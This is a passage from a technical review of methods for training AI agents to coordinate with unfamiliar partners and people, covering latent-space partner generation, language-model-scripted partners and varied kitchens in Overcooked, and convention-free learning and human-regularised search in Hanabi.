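The 80 participants, recruited online, played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. Four agents had each trained with an FCP, MEP or CoMeDi population or with a human clone (PPO_BC). Another four had trained with autoencoders fitted to the same sources, and the ninth used the human-adapted version. The games took place in Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter, the variant with onion and tomato soup in which the clone-trained agent had outscored both FCP and MEP.

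In Multi-Strategy Counter, training with partners drawn from an autoencoder fitted to the artificial MEP population raised MEP's average from 64 points to 88. The autoencoder used no human data, yet the agent scored about as well as the clone-trained one, which averaged 85.

Adding human data helped further, and the human-adapted agent scored highest in both kitchens, beating the strongest older method by 60 per cent in Counter Circuit and 43 per cent in Multi-Strategy Counter. Since only one human-adapted agent played with people, it is unclear how much of the gain came from fine-tuning and how much from choosing partners near the human games. Human games alone were less useful. An autoencoder trained only on them improved on the clone in just one kitchen, although people rated the resulting agent more favourably in the other.

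GAMMA also depends on what its source population can do. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes, so the autoencoder trained on their games didn't either, and agents trained with either did poorly with people in Multi-Strategy Counter. An autoencoder can combine the styles in its training games, but it is unlikely to produce a recipe that appears in none of them.

### Searching the latent space for difficult partners

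Random draws spend much of the cooperator's practice on styles it already handles. Chaudhary and colleagues added an adversary, a small network that chooses z to find partners the cooperator plays badly with. Their method is called GOAT. The adversary maximises regret:

regret = J(partner, partner) − J(partner, cooperator)

If a partner scores 100 with its own copy and 40 with the cooperator, the regret is 60. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its own copy, so an adversary maximising regret gains nothing by choosing it. When the researchers instead had the adversary minimise the joint score, it chose partners like that.

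CoMeDi's similar objective produced handshakes and sabotage as a side effect. GOAT's adversary has less opportunity to produce them because it can choose z but cannot change the decoder.

In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38 per cent higher than GAMMA in Multi-Strategy Counter. The p-values are surprisingly small for 40 people playing six games each (one is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰), so the size of the lead is more informative. In Counter Circuit, GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA or MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. This is hard to reconcile with the 60 per cent gain that Liang and colleagues' human-adapted agent made in the same kitchen, unless the later MEP agent was much better trained. The study did not compare GOAT with the human-adapted agent, so it is unclear whether search can replace the human games.

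### PopGen: from a description to a program

PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues published in October 2026, needs no recorded games. It uses a written description of the task to prompt a language model for playing styles, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and the probability of each. Asking for probabilities tends to bring out less obvious answers. The model produces about twice as many styles as needed, and a second request merges them and keeps the best.

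To measure variety, the researchers convert each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They scale every embedding to length 1 and average the distance between all pairs:

D = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ √( 2(1 − eₖ · eₗ) )

Here K is the number of descriptions, eₖ and eₗ are the embeddings of two of them, and the sum covers each pair once. Identical embeddings are 0 apart, and embeddings at right angles are about 1.41 apart.

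Nonsense could score well on this measure, so another language model grades each description from 0 to 5 on each of realism, relevance and specificity. When the researchers asked for 30 styles in separate requests, the descriptions averaged 14.45 out of 15 for quality but only 0.45 for diversity, because the model kept generating the same ideas. PopGen's descriptions averaged 12.74 for quality and 0.73 for diversity.

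In the second stage, a language model turns each description into a short Python program that plays the game. The program plays M practice episodes from different starting positions, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, judges whether each episode fits the description. The share that does is the adherence score:

Adh(π, b) = (1/M) × Σ VLM(τₘ, b)

where π is the program, b the description, and VLM(τₘ, b) is 1 if episode m fits and 0 if not. If the score is too low, another language model diagnoses the problem and the first one rewrites the program, for up to five attempts. In one case, the diagnosis led to the correction of a program that had confused north and south.

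From starting positions that weren't used in the revisions, average adherence was 57 per cent for the first attempts and 66 per cent for the best ones. Even with the best attempts, about a third of the episodes didn't fit their descriptions, although the judge could accept a clear effort that the game or the other player had blocked.

Programs were still better than the main alternative, in which a language model writes a reward function for each described style and an agent is trained to maximise it. Li, Yuan and colleagues used this method in 2025 in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*. When Teiletche and colleagues applied both approaches to the same descriptions, the reward-trained partners averaged 43 per cent adherence, and cooperators trained with them scored lower in all four test games than those trained with the programs.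 Writing a program took about 8 seconds, while training a partner took 48 minutes.

### Four games with scripted strangers

Teiletche and colleagues trained each cooperator with four PopGen partners, giving it more practice with the partners it scored poorly with, as in MEP. They compared these cooperators with others trained on populations from older methods, using four games. In the first, two players have to meet at one of four landmarks. In the second, they collect food that may be too heavy for one player, and in the third, they can catch rabbits alone or stags together. The fourth is Overcooked in a large room, with points for separate jobs as well as for finished soups.

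Each cooperator then played with four new partners per game. The table gives the average score over five training runs, with the score for the worst of the four partners in brackets.

| Game | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP | FCP | Self-play population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 1.70 (1.41) | 1.56 (1.40) | 1.45 (0.62) | 0.93 (0) | 1.01 (0) |
| Foraging | 0.87 (0.76) | 0.59 (0.49) | 0.72 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.81 (0.71) |
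| Hunting | 1.59 (1.33) | 1.02 (0.64) | 1.30 (0.98) | 1.27 (1.07) | 1.21 (1.04) |
| Overcooked | 120.9 (31.2) | 86.3 (11.2) | 33.8 (2.3) | 40.5 (0) | 63.4 (0) |

PopGen has the highest figure in every row, but its worst-case score in Overcooked varied greatly between runs, with an average of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 44.6. Because scores can't be negative, at least three of the five runs must have scored below that average.

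PopGen's lead in Overcooked also came mainly from one partner, which filled the pot and started cooking but never served the soup. With that partner, PopGen's cooperator averaged 341 points and CoMeDi's averaged 81. With the two partners that only served soup, CoMeDi's cooperator did better, scoring 141 to 53 with one and 112 to 53 with the other.

The zeros for FCP and self-play reflect these particular populations more than the methods. Serving made up 0 per cent, after rounding, of the jobs done by each of the 20 self-play agents used. The agents mostly moved onions, so cooperators that trained with them never learned to load a pot and could not help a partner that only served. Teiletche and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the agents. But self-play agents in other studies routinely deliver soup, so these may have trained too briefly or learned to collect only the points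 for smaller jobs. Each FCP population also came from only four training runs, compared with 32 in the original study.

The researchers scripted all the new partners without a language model and kept them hidden from PopGen, which rules out direct copying. But a chef that only fetches onions or only serves is the sort of partner that a written description produces, so the test suits PopGen's training. A person is less likely to stick to one task and will usually do something about an empty pot. In the previous section, HSP's large lead with a scripted tomato cook disappeared when people played in the same kitchen. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a human study.

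PopGen's cooperator learned to change roles to suit its partner. When its partner filled and started the pot, it served about eight soups per episode and loaded almost no onions. When its partner only served, it loaded about five onions and served nothing. A separate Overcooked experiment kept the pool at eight partners but varied how many were distinct. With one or two distinct styles, every cooperator failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the average worst-case score rose to as much as 39. Because the pool size was fixed, the gain came from the partners' variety.

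### When are two trajectories the same strategy?

Teiletche and colleagues object that measures such as TrajeDi's count two chefs as different even if they do the same job by different routes. A cooperator learns little about other jobs from a population with only one main job, such as the self-play agents above, which mostly moved onions.

But sometimes the route matters. In the corridor, partners who keep left and partners who keep right do the same job, and a description such as "walks briskly to the other end" fits both. A cooperator that has met only one kind will still collide with the other. The same is true of clockwise and anticlockwise chefs in Coordination Ring. PopGen's Overcooked tests took place in a large room, where chefs probably have less trouble getting past each other.

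Text embeddings can understate or overstate how differently two partners behave. "Always goes clockwise" and "always goes anticlockwise" are nearly the same sentence, while "a tireless onion specialist" and "keeps the pot full and ignores the plates" share few words but could describe the same chef. PopGen also measures the variety of the descriptions rather than the programs, and two distinct descriptions may lead to programs that play alike, especially when a third of episodes don't match their descriptions.

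CoMeDi tests whether two partners score badly together, which is closer to what matters for training, despite the risk of sabotage. A designer could combine the two ideas by having a language model propose styles and keeping only the programs that call for different responses from the cooperator.

### Does a language model know how people play?

PopGen's realism grade comes from a language model that sees the description and the rules but no human games. The model is instructed to give 3 out of 5 to a style that even 0.01 per cent of players might adopt. This threshold is reasonable for including rare styles, but the grade doesn't measure how common they are. Language models learn from human writing, so the styles they suggest are unlikely to be arbitrary, but a high grade shows only that a similar model found the suggestion realistic.

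*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such opinions. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell Bob which it is, but they have not agreed on what the light means. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each justified its choice as the natural one.

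The models' choices also changed when the researchers renamed the signals "red" and "blue" or translated the game into German. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal in about 5 per cent of cases, down from 75, even though it had no consistent convention to rely on. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

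This evidence is about how models play with each other, not with people, so it doesn't directly test the models' descriptions of human players. PopGen also needs a range of plausible styles rather than one correct convention, so disagreement between models could be useful if a designer asked several of them for partners. But the evidence does show that a model's confidence that a convention is natural is only weak evidence that a stranger will follow it.

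In *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025), Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues recruited 54 people to play Steakhouse, a more complicated relative of Overcooked, in pairs. Only some pairs could talk. The researchers also had language models play, each with a written personality. A search algorithm repeatedly rewrote the personalities, keeping those that produced high scores and different divisions of labour. The resulting teams reproduced trends in how talking affected the human teams. However, the researchers chose which kinds of variety to search for, though their human study did show that people vary in how they divide the work. Matching a trend across teams also doesn't mean that any one artificial player acts like a person.

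Checking each program against recorded behaviour is a stricter test. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a short record of someone's actions and asked for programs that could explain it. Their method, ROTE, then weights each program λ by Bayes' rule:

p(λ | record) ∝ p(λ) × Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

Here p(λ) is the program's weight before the comparison, oᵢ is what the player saw and aᵢ is what they did. The action a program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, a ratio of 45. If two programs start with equal weight and one predicts nine of ten actions correctly while the other predicts six, the first ends up with 45³, or about 91,000, times the weight of the second, which then has almost no influence.

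ROTE predicted people's next moves in a grid world about as well as other people did, and better than behaviour cloning. The task favoured programs, because the researchers had asked the ten people they recorded to act out simple routines alone. Human observers still predicted some of these routines much better than ROTE did, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

The same weighting could be applied to PopGen's partner programs, using the few human games available for Overcooked. Much like human-adapted sampling in GAMMA, it would give the cooperator more practice with styles that people use. It could not add a style that the language model had never proposed, and with so few games, it could easily remove a rare style that some people do use.

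## Varying the task as well as the partner

Most of the cooperators described so far were trained and tested in the same kitchen. In a single kitchen, an agent can do well by memorising moves, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there. It may then fail when an unfamiliar partner pushes it off its usual route. If so, it may need to practise in more kitchens rather than with more partners.

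Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019. They wanted to train one agent to work in arbitrary kitchens, and conjectured that the wider range of situations would require more general ways of coordinating. Agents trained by self-play might then work better with people, because they would be "forced to learn the same protocols that humans would use".

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of this idea without human players. They trained agents in four games, including a version of Overcooked, on 1 to 10,000 computer-generated levels, then tried them on 100 new ones. In all four games, training on more levels improved scores on new levels, though scores on the training levels tended to fall slightly. Training with more varied co-players helped in only some of the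 games.

### Self-play in a new kitchen every game

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, carried out the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play in a newly generated kitchen each episode. It relies on variety in the task (environment diversity) instead of variety in the partners. The agent learns the policy π that maximises

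average over kitchens m of J(π, π; m)

where J(π, π; m) is the expected return when the agent plays with its own copy in kitchen m. Training against a population instead averages over partners in one kitchen.

Jha and colleagues first tried CEC in a small game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score while they occupy different goal squares. In the standard version, both goals are equally far from both players, so "red goes up, blue goes down" works as well as the reverse. Self-play agents pick one of these conventions and fail with partners that picked the other. An FCP agent can learn to take whichever goal its partner leaves free, but it fails if the goals move by even a few squares.

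CEC agents trained with the players and goals in random positions, but never in the standard arrangement. When agents from separate training runs were paired in that arrangement, they scored 0.931, while a player that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955. Random positions make a rule such as "red goes up" unreliable, because there may be no goal in that direction. Often one player is closer to a goal, so agents in every run have the same reason to send that player there.

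The advantage shrank when there were more good solutions. In a version where players could use either of two pairs of goals, CEC scored only 0.404 with unfamiliar partners in the standard arrangement, though FCP scored lower, at 0.251.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It keeps only the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and puts onions, plates, a pot and a serving counter where the chefs can reach them. It then adds a second set at random and turns about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. If the objects end up where they are in a standard kitchen, the program starts again, so the agent never trains in the kitchens used for testing.

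After 3 billion steps of training, CEC agents from separate runs averaged about 131 points when playing together in the five standard kitchens. FCP agents scored less, even though they had trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP agents scored zero.

### CEC with 80 people

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half to play in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. People scored more with CEC agents than with FCP agents (p < .001) or ordinary self-play agents, but less than with agents trained using E3T. They still rated CEC agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable than the others, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the CEC agents' tendency to get out of the way may have lowered scores, especially when the person was playing badly.

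These results challenge the idea that an agent needs to train with a population of partners. CEC had only played with copies of itself, and unlike FCP, it had never trained in the test kitchens. E3T doesn't use a population either. It trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. However, FCP was the only population method in the study, so the results don't show that CEC would beat newer population methods.

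Training populations also takes a lot of compute if every kitchen needs a new one. FCP agents did badly when paired with people in a kitchen the agents had not trained in. CEC trains a single policy for all the kitchens its generator can produce.

### How new were the test kitchens?

CEC had not trained in the exact test kitchens, but it had trained in kitchens with the same walls. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object that training on variations of the test kitchens assumes the designer knows what the test will look like. They generated kitchens without using the standard walls and tried several methods of choosing which ones to train agents in. Only one combination of method and network generalised even partially to new kitchens. But their generators could produce kitchens in which nobody could make a soup, so the agents may have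 wasted some of their practice.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for CEC over FCP in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, which presents their own method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC). They trained ten agents by each method and paired agents from separate runs.

| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | CEC | SBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
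| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |

CEC averages 132 in these four kitchens, close to the 131 that Jha and colleagues reported for all five, so the two groups seem to disagree mainly about how well FCP does. FCP averages 160 here, which suggests that training with a well-trained population of partners can still produce better results than training in varied kitchens when the designer knows where the agent will work.

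SBC gets some of the benefit of varied kitchens without changing the kitchen. It penalises the partners for coming close to certain situations, so they have to find another way to work, much as they would if something blocked their usual route. The cooperator then practises with these partners and with copies of itself, without the penalty. In a test with 40 people, SBC scored highest in all five kitchens. Unlike CEC, it doesn't need access to the program that builds the kitchens.

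### Training a population across many kitchens

The first attempt to vary both the kitchens and the partners failed. Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T's partly random partners, and the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that random partners in constantly changing kitchens made learning too difficult without a larger network and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later succeeded with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which replaces the random partners with trained ones. They used CEC to train six agents separately across many kitchens, then froze early, middle and late checkpoints of each, as in FCP. The cooperator trained with these partners, also across many kitchens.

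The cooperator also had to predict the next state of the game, meaning where everything in the kitchen would be one step later. Its network summarises the game so far in a list of numbers, z, which it uses both to choose an action and to make the prediction. Training maximises

expected return − λ × average of [ −ln p(next state | z, own action) ]

where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, and λ sets the importance of the prediction.

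To predict the next state well, the network has to predict its partner's action. The next state depends on the current state, the rules of the game and both players' actions, but the network receives only its own action as input, not its partner's. For example, if a pot contains one onion and the partner is standing beside it with another, the pot could contain one onion or two a moment later, depending on what the partner does.

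Remembering what the partner has done also helps, as the corridor shows. If half of all partners always keep left and the rest always keep right, a network that ignores the past can only give each side a probability of 0.5. Its prediction error is ln 2, or 0.69, at every pass, and 6.9 over ten passes. A network that remembers the first pass has an error of 0.69 on that pass and almost none afterwards. Prediction also provides feedback at every step, whereas the reward for a soup comes only after many steps.

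In simulation, removing the prediction task clearly lowered the scores of CECP agents paired with agents from other runs. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with people.

### Foraging, and 73 people in two kitchens

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a foraging game in which two agents score only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and FCP failed when the goal positions were new. CEC handled new goal positions with a familiar partner, but when the partner was also new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

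Conventions could explain a loss of this size. If two agents each had a fixed but arbitrary way of choosing, they would agree only about half the time, as in the corridor.

For the human study, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 73 people to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one game with each of six agents, which were trained with CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The CECP agent's average score across the two kitchens was significantly higher than that of every other agent. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less.

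CECP had never trained in either kitchen, while FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in the one where they were playing. However, CECP used the same kitchen generator as CEC, so it had practised in kitchens with the same walls. The study also left out SBC and E3T, and E3T had outscored CEC with people in 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that training with varied partners improves on CEC, but it doesn't show that CECP is the best method.

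### What CECP learned about its partner's skill

A simple classifier could estimate a partner's skill from the CECP agent's internal activity. The same analysis did not work on a CEC agent, which had played only with copies of itself.

In all five standard kitchens, the CECP agent's choice of action in a given situation also depended on how well trained its partner was (p < .001). In Cramped Room, for instance, one agent tended to move away from a poorly trained partner. The agent also predicted where people would move better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, perhaps only because skilled players are easier to predict.

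The prediction task may not be necessary for learning about skill. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* reports that Overcooked agents with memory learned to represent their partners' abilities by playing with varied partners, without any extra task. CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task, so comparing the two can't show which change was responsible. Zhang and colleagues caution that the agent's internal activity reflects a partner's general skill rather than what that partner intends to do next.

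### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Varying the kitchen during training removes some arbitrary conventions. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary self-play agent that always circled clockwise struggled to work with another that always circled anticlockwise. A CEC agent could work with either. It moved around more of the kitchen and spent most of its time near the pots, ingredients and serving counter.

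But separate CEC runs still produce agents with different habits. Zhang and colleagues compared eight CEC agents in situations taken from their games. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some carried an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise. They also measured how much the agents' choices differed in each kitchen, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if all the agents behave alike. The table compares the CEC agents with eight agents that were trained only in the kitchen being tested and served as partners for FCP.

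| Kitchen | Trained across many kitchens | Trained in this kitchen only |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.387 | 0.242 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 |
| Cramped Room | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.308 | 0.281 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.309 |

On average, training across many kitchens made the agents hardly any more alike. The measure also counts differences that wouldn't hinder a partner, so the remaining conventions may be less harmful than they appear. Even so, the 2019 conjecture was only partly right, because agents still circled the ring in opposite directions, which they would not do if they had all learned the same protocols as people.

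Conventions are harder to remove when players have to exchange information. Gessler and colleagues designed kitchens in which only one chef can see which soup to make, and players lose points for making the wrong one. That chef can give up points to show its partner the recipe, but self-play agents instead learn signals that don't lose points, such as putting an ingredient on a certain counter. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with agents from other training runs.

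In the original kitchens, starting practice games from varied situations recovered most of the points that agents lost with unfamiliar partners. In this kitchen, where recipes are hidden, it raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17. An FCP agent, which had practised with varied partners, averaged 46 here but scored between 1 and 23 in the other five kitchens with hidden recipes. Zhang and colleagues have not tested CECP in kitchens like these yet. Moving the pots and counters gives agents no reason to choose one signal over another, so practising in more kitchens is unlikely, on its own, to teach them what a person would mean by a signal.

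## Keeping to human conventions in Hanabi and Diplomacy

Success in the card game Hanabi depends mostly on understanding what a partner means by a signal. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to play each colour in order. Each correctly played card scores a point, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. This uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and a discard restores one. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three usually scores 0.

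### Why self-play invents codes

A Hanabi player can give ten possible hints and might want to send ten instructions: play or discard any one of the partner's five cards. Two players can therefore do well with a code in which each hint stands for an instruction, whatever colour or number the hint names. A hint has to match at least one card, so no such code works with every hand, but many work about equally well, and each self-play run settles on its own code.

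In the 2020 study that introduced zero-shot coordination, Hu and colleagues trained 12 self-play agents with varied networks. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

### Other-Play

The same study proposed a remedy that needs no human data. Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. It maximises

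average over relabellings φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ(π) is the agent's own policy after a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, known as a symmetry.

In the lever game described earlier, one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are worth 1. Swapping the labels of those nine changes nothing. If an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p, its average score is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The first term covers the cases in which both players pull the 0.9 lever. The second covers those in which both pull one of the other nine, where the relabelling makes their choices match only one time in nine. The score is 0.11 when p is 0, 0.25 when p is a half and 0.9 when p is 1, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

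*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging its five colours. During training, each player sees the colours in its own random arrangement, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code in which blue has a special meaning therefore fails.

Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. A simpler change, requiring agents to also predict whether each of their cards was playable, raised the average to 17.65 on its own and to 22.07 when combined with Other-Play.

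Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives. Those with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, while those with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. With the same decks, the Other-Play agent did better 15 times, tied twice and did worse three times (p = .004).

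This self-play agent was stronger than those in the cross-play comparison. It averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but it still did badly with people.

Other-Play leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One of its agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are rearranged. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives a smaller example, in which two players choose between two levers twice. If they match the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-Play allows either convention, and an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches. The designer also has to know the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them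 is computationally hard.

Other-Play seems robust to differences in how people program it. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used 11 versions of the method to train agents to play Yokai, another cooperative game. The agents averaged 4.89 with partners trained by the same version and 4.85 with partners trained by a different one. However, all 11 versions used the same learning algorithm, and the researchers left out another 11 that played poorly.

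### Off-belief learning

An agent that takes every hint literally cannot use a secret code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them, but to expect both players to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from then on. The agent estimates the value of an action by considering which hidden cards would be likely if π₀ had chosen the earlier actions, then calculating the expected return from taking the action and following π₁ afterwards.

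At the first level, π₀ acts at random. If a random player points out a green card, the hint shows that the card is green but gives no reason to think it is playable. The agent can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts.

The researchers tested this in the original version of the cat-and-dog game described earlier. Alice can signal with the light, give up points to show Bob the animal or, in this version, end the game for 1 point. Separately trained self-play agents used the light, and about half the pairs scored 10 while the rest scored −10. Off-belief agents always showed the animal and scored 5. A random Alice would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so guessing from the light scores 0 on average.

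The agent assumes random play only for past moves. This limit matters because an agent trained as the best response to a random partner expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal, so it ends the game for 1 point.

The researchers proved that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ in turn-based games, so separate training runs should produce the same policy. They then repeated the process to train a level 2 agent, which interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had chosen them. This lets it infer that a partner probably had a good reason for a hint. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi.

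| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost 21 without any conventions, so the conventions at higher levels add only about three points. Hu and colleagues did not test the agents with people. In the two-player tests by Dizdarević and colleagues described earlier, off-belief learning was the method that beat the clone-trained agent without using human data.

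### What people read into a hint

An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions may still not know the ones people use. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) estimates the effect of these conventions by calculating, for each card someone plays, the probability that it will fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If eight possibilities are equally likely and three of them would be playable, that probability is 5/8. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

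In games between people, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. A gap can also arise without an agreed convention, for example if a partner tends to point out playable cards.

The researchers also analysed about 2,000 older games in which people played with one of three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, while the third just gave information. Based on the literal content of the hints, the cards that people played were about equally risky with all three. But their plays failed 34.4 per cent of the time with the agent that just gave information, compared with as little as 14.4 per cent with the others. People apparently looked for intentions in the hints even when there were none. Two of the 228 participants made over half of the plays, but the pattern also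 held when the researchers compared games that the same people played with different agents.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked at which conventions people and off-belief agents share. Both often play a card as soon as their partner points out its colour. The gap in these cases was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5 agents.

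People playing Hanabi use a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get a partner to play a different one from an agreed position. In 193 cases, someone played a card that had received no hint right after a colour hint about another card. Judged by the hints' literal meaning alone, these plays had a 69.6 per cent chance of failing, but only 5.7 per cent failed. Level 5 agents rarely made such plays and gained little from them. They still averaged 24.16 points with copies of themselves, while the people averaged 18.52, so the agents had learned an effective system that lacked part of the human one.

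These people came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, but casual players may never have heard of the finesse. An agent needs to know which conventions its partner uses, and it has to learn this from human games or by watching the partner.

### Search with a penalty for departing from human play

A behaviour clone learns human conventions along with human mistakes, and adds some mistakes of its own. Search can correct mistakes by simulating what would follow from each possible action, but it can also lead an agent to abandon the conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, balanced the two with a method called piKL. It chooses the policy π that maximises

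Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[ π(a) / τ(a) ]

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, τ is the anchor policy, which is trained to imitate human players, and λ sets the size of the KL penalty.

To find the best policy, consider

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

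Q(a) = λ ln[ π*(a) / τ(a) ] + λ ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels τ and leaves

λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, in which each action's probability is proportional to its probability under the human policy times exp(value/λ).

Suppose a Hanabi player has three options, with values measured in final points.

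| Action | Value | Human policy | λ = 10 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual move | 18 | 60% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| A common mistake | 12 | 30% | 18.8% | 0.1% |
| A clever, rare move | 19 | 10% | 12.6% | 31.2% |

With λ at 1, the policy almost never makes the mistake, but it still chooses the usual move more often than the rare one. People choose the usual move six times as often as the rare one, and the rare move's one-point advantage outweighs that difference only when λ is below about 0.56. The agent therefore avoids serious errors while mostly keeping to the conventions its partner expects.

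In games like Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once, an action's value depends on what the other players do, so the algorithm simulates all the players and repeatedly updates each one's policy in response to the others.

In Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. It predicted 63.6 per cent of human moves and averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. When one of the two players used piKL with λ set to 2, the average rose to 22.4, and accuracy on human moves fell only to 62.4 per cent. Search without a penalty raised the average slightly more, to 22.8, but predicted just 25.3 per cent of human moves.

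In chess, the original Maia study had found that search made predictions of human moves worse. With better settings, search raised one Maia network's accuracy in predicting moves by players at the rating it was trained on from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent.

### Playing Hanabi with strangers and experts

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used piKL in three steps to build a partner for people.

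1. Generate 250,000 games with piKL, using values of λ around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and train a network to imitate them. The result is a human model with adjustable skill, since a lower λ gives a stronger player.
2. Train an agent as the best response to this model, with a small penalty for departing from the original clone. The penalty discourages odd moves that work only because of the model's errors.
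3. While playing with people, search ahead with a large penalty for departing from the trained agent's policy, so that the search changes its move mainly to prevent a serious mistake.

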